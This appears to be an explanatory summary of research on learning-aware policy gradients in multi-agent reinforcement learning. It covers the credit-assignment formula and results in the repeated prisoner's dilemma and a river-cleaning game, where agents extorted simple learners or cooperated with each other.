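*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) adds the other agents' policy parameters to the hidden state. Those agents' learning rule becomes part of the transition function, and one long episode covers many episodes of the original game. If the learning rule stays fixed, the result is a partially observable MDP with one agent. That agent can't see the parameters, so its policy depends on a history that runs across episodes and contains some evidence of how the others have changed.

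The method also has to change how the agent assigns credit. A simple learner typically plays $B$ games in parallel and updates its policy from all of them, so an action in one game affects its later play in every game. The credit for an action in game $b$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big( G_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} G_{b'}^{\text{later}} \Big),$$

where $G_b^{\text{now}}$ is the rest of the current episode's return in game $b$, and $G_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is the return from all later episodes in game $b'$. Crediting an action only with later returns in its own game underweights the future by a factor of $B$. Earlier methods made errors of this kind.

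Meulemans and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the outcome depended on who else was in the group:

- **Against simple learners**, learning-aware agents extorted them, pushing them to cooperate while defecting more themselves.
- **Against each other, after training on simple learners**, learning-aware agents moved from extortion to cooperation.
- **In a mixed group from the start**, the learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate with one another.
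- **In a group of learning-aware agents only**, they never escaped mutual defection.

Meulemans and colleagues explain the last result by what the agents can observe. Simple learners change their policies within the long episode, so a learning-aware agent can observe that its behaviour affects theirs. Learning-aware agents update only after the long episode ends, so none of them observes another learning. Each again faces partners that change between episodes for reasons outside its state, so the reduction to a single agent no longer holds.

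The agents showed most of this pattern with neural networks, and also in a two-player game about cleaning a shared river. In the river game, they cooperated with one another and got simple learners to do more of the cleaning, though the simple learners also earned more than they did against agents trained with the earlier methods. Both games are small and have only two players at a time.
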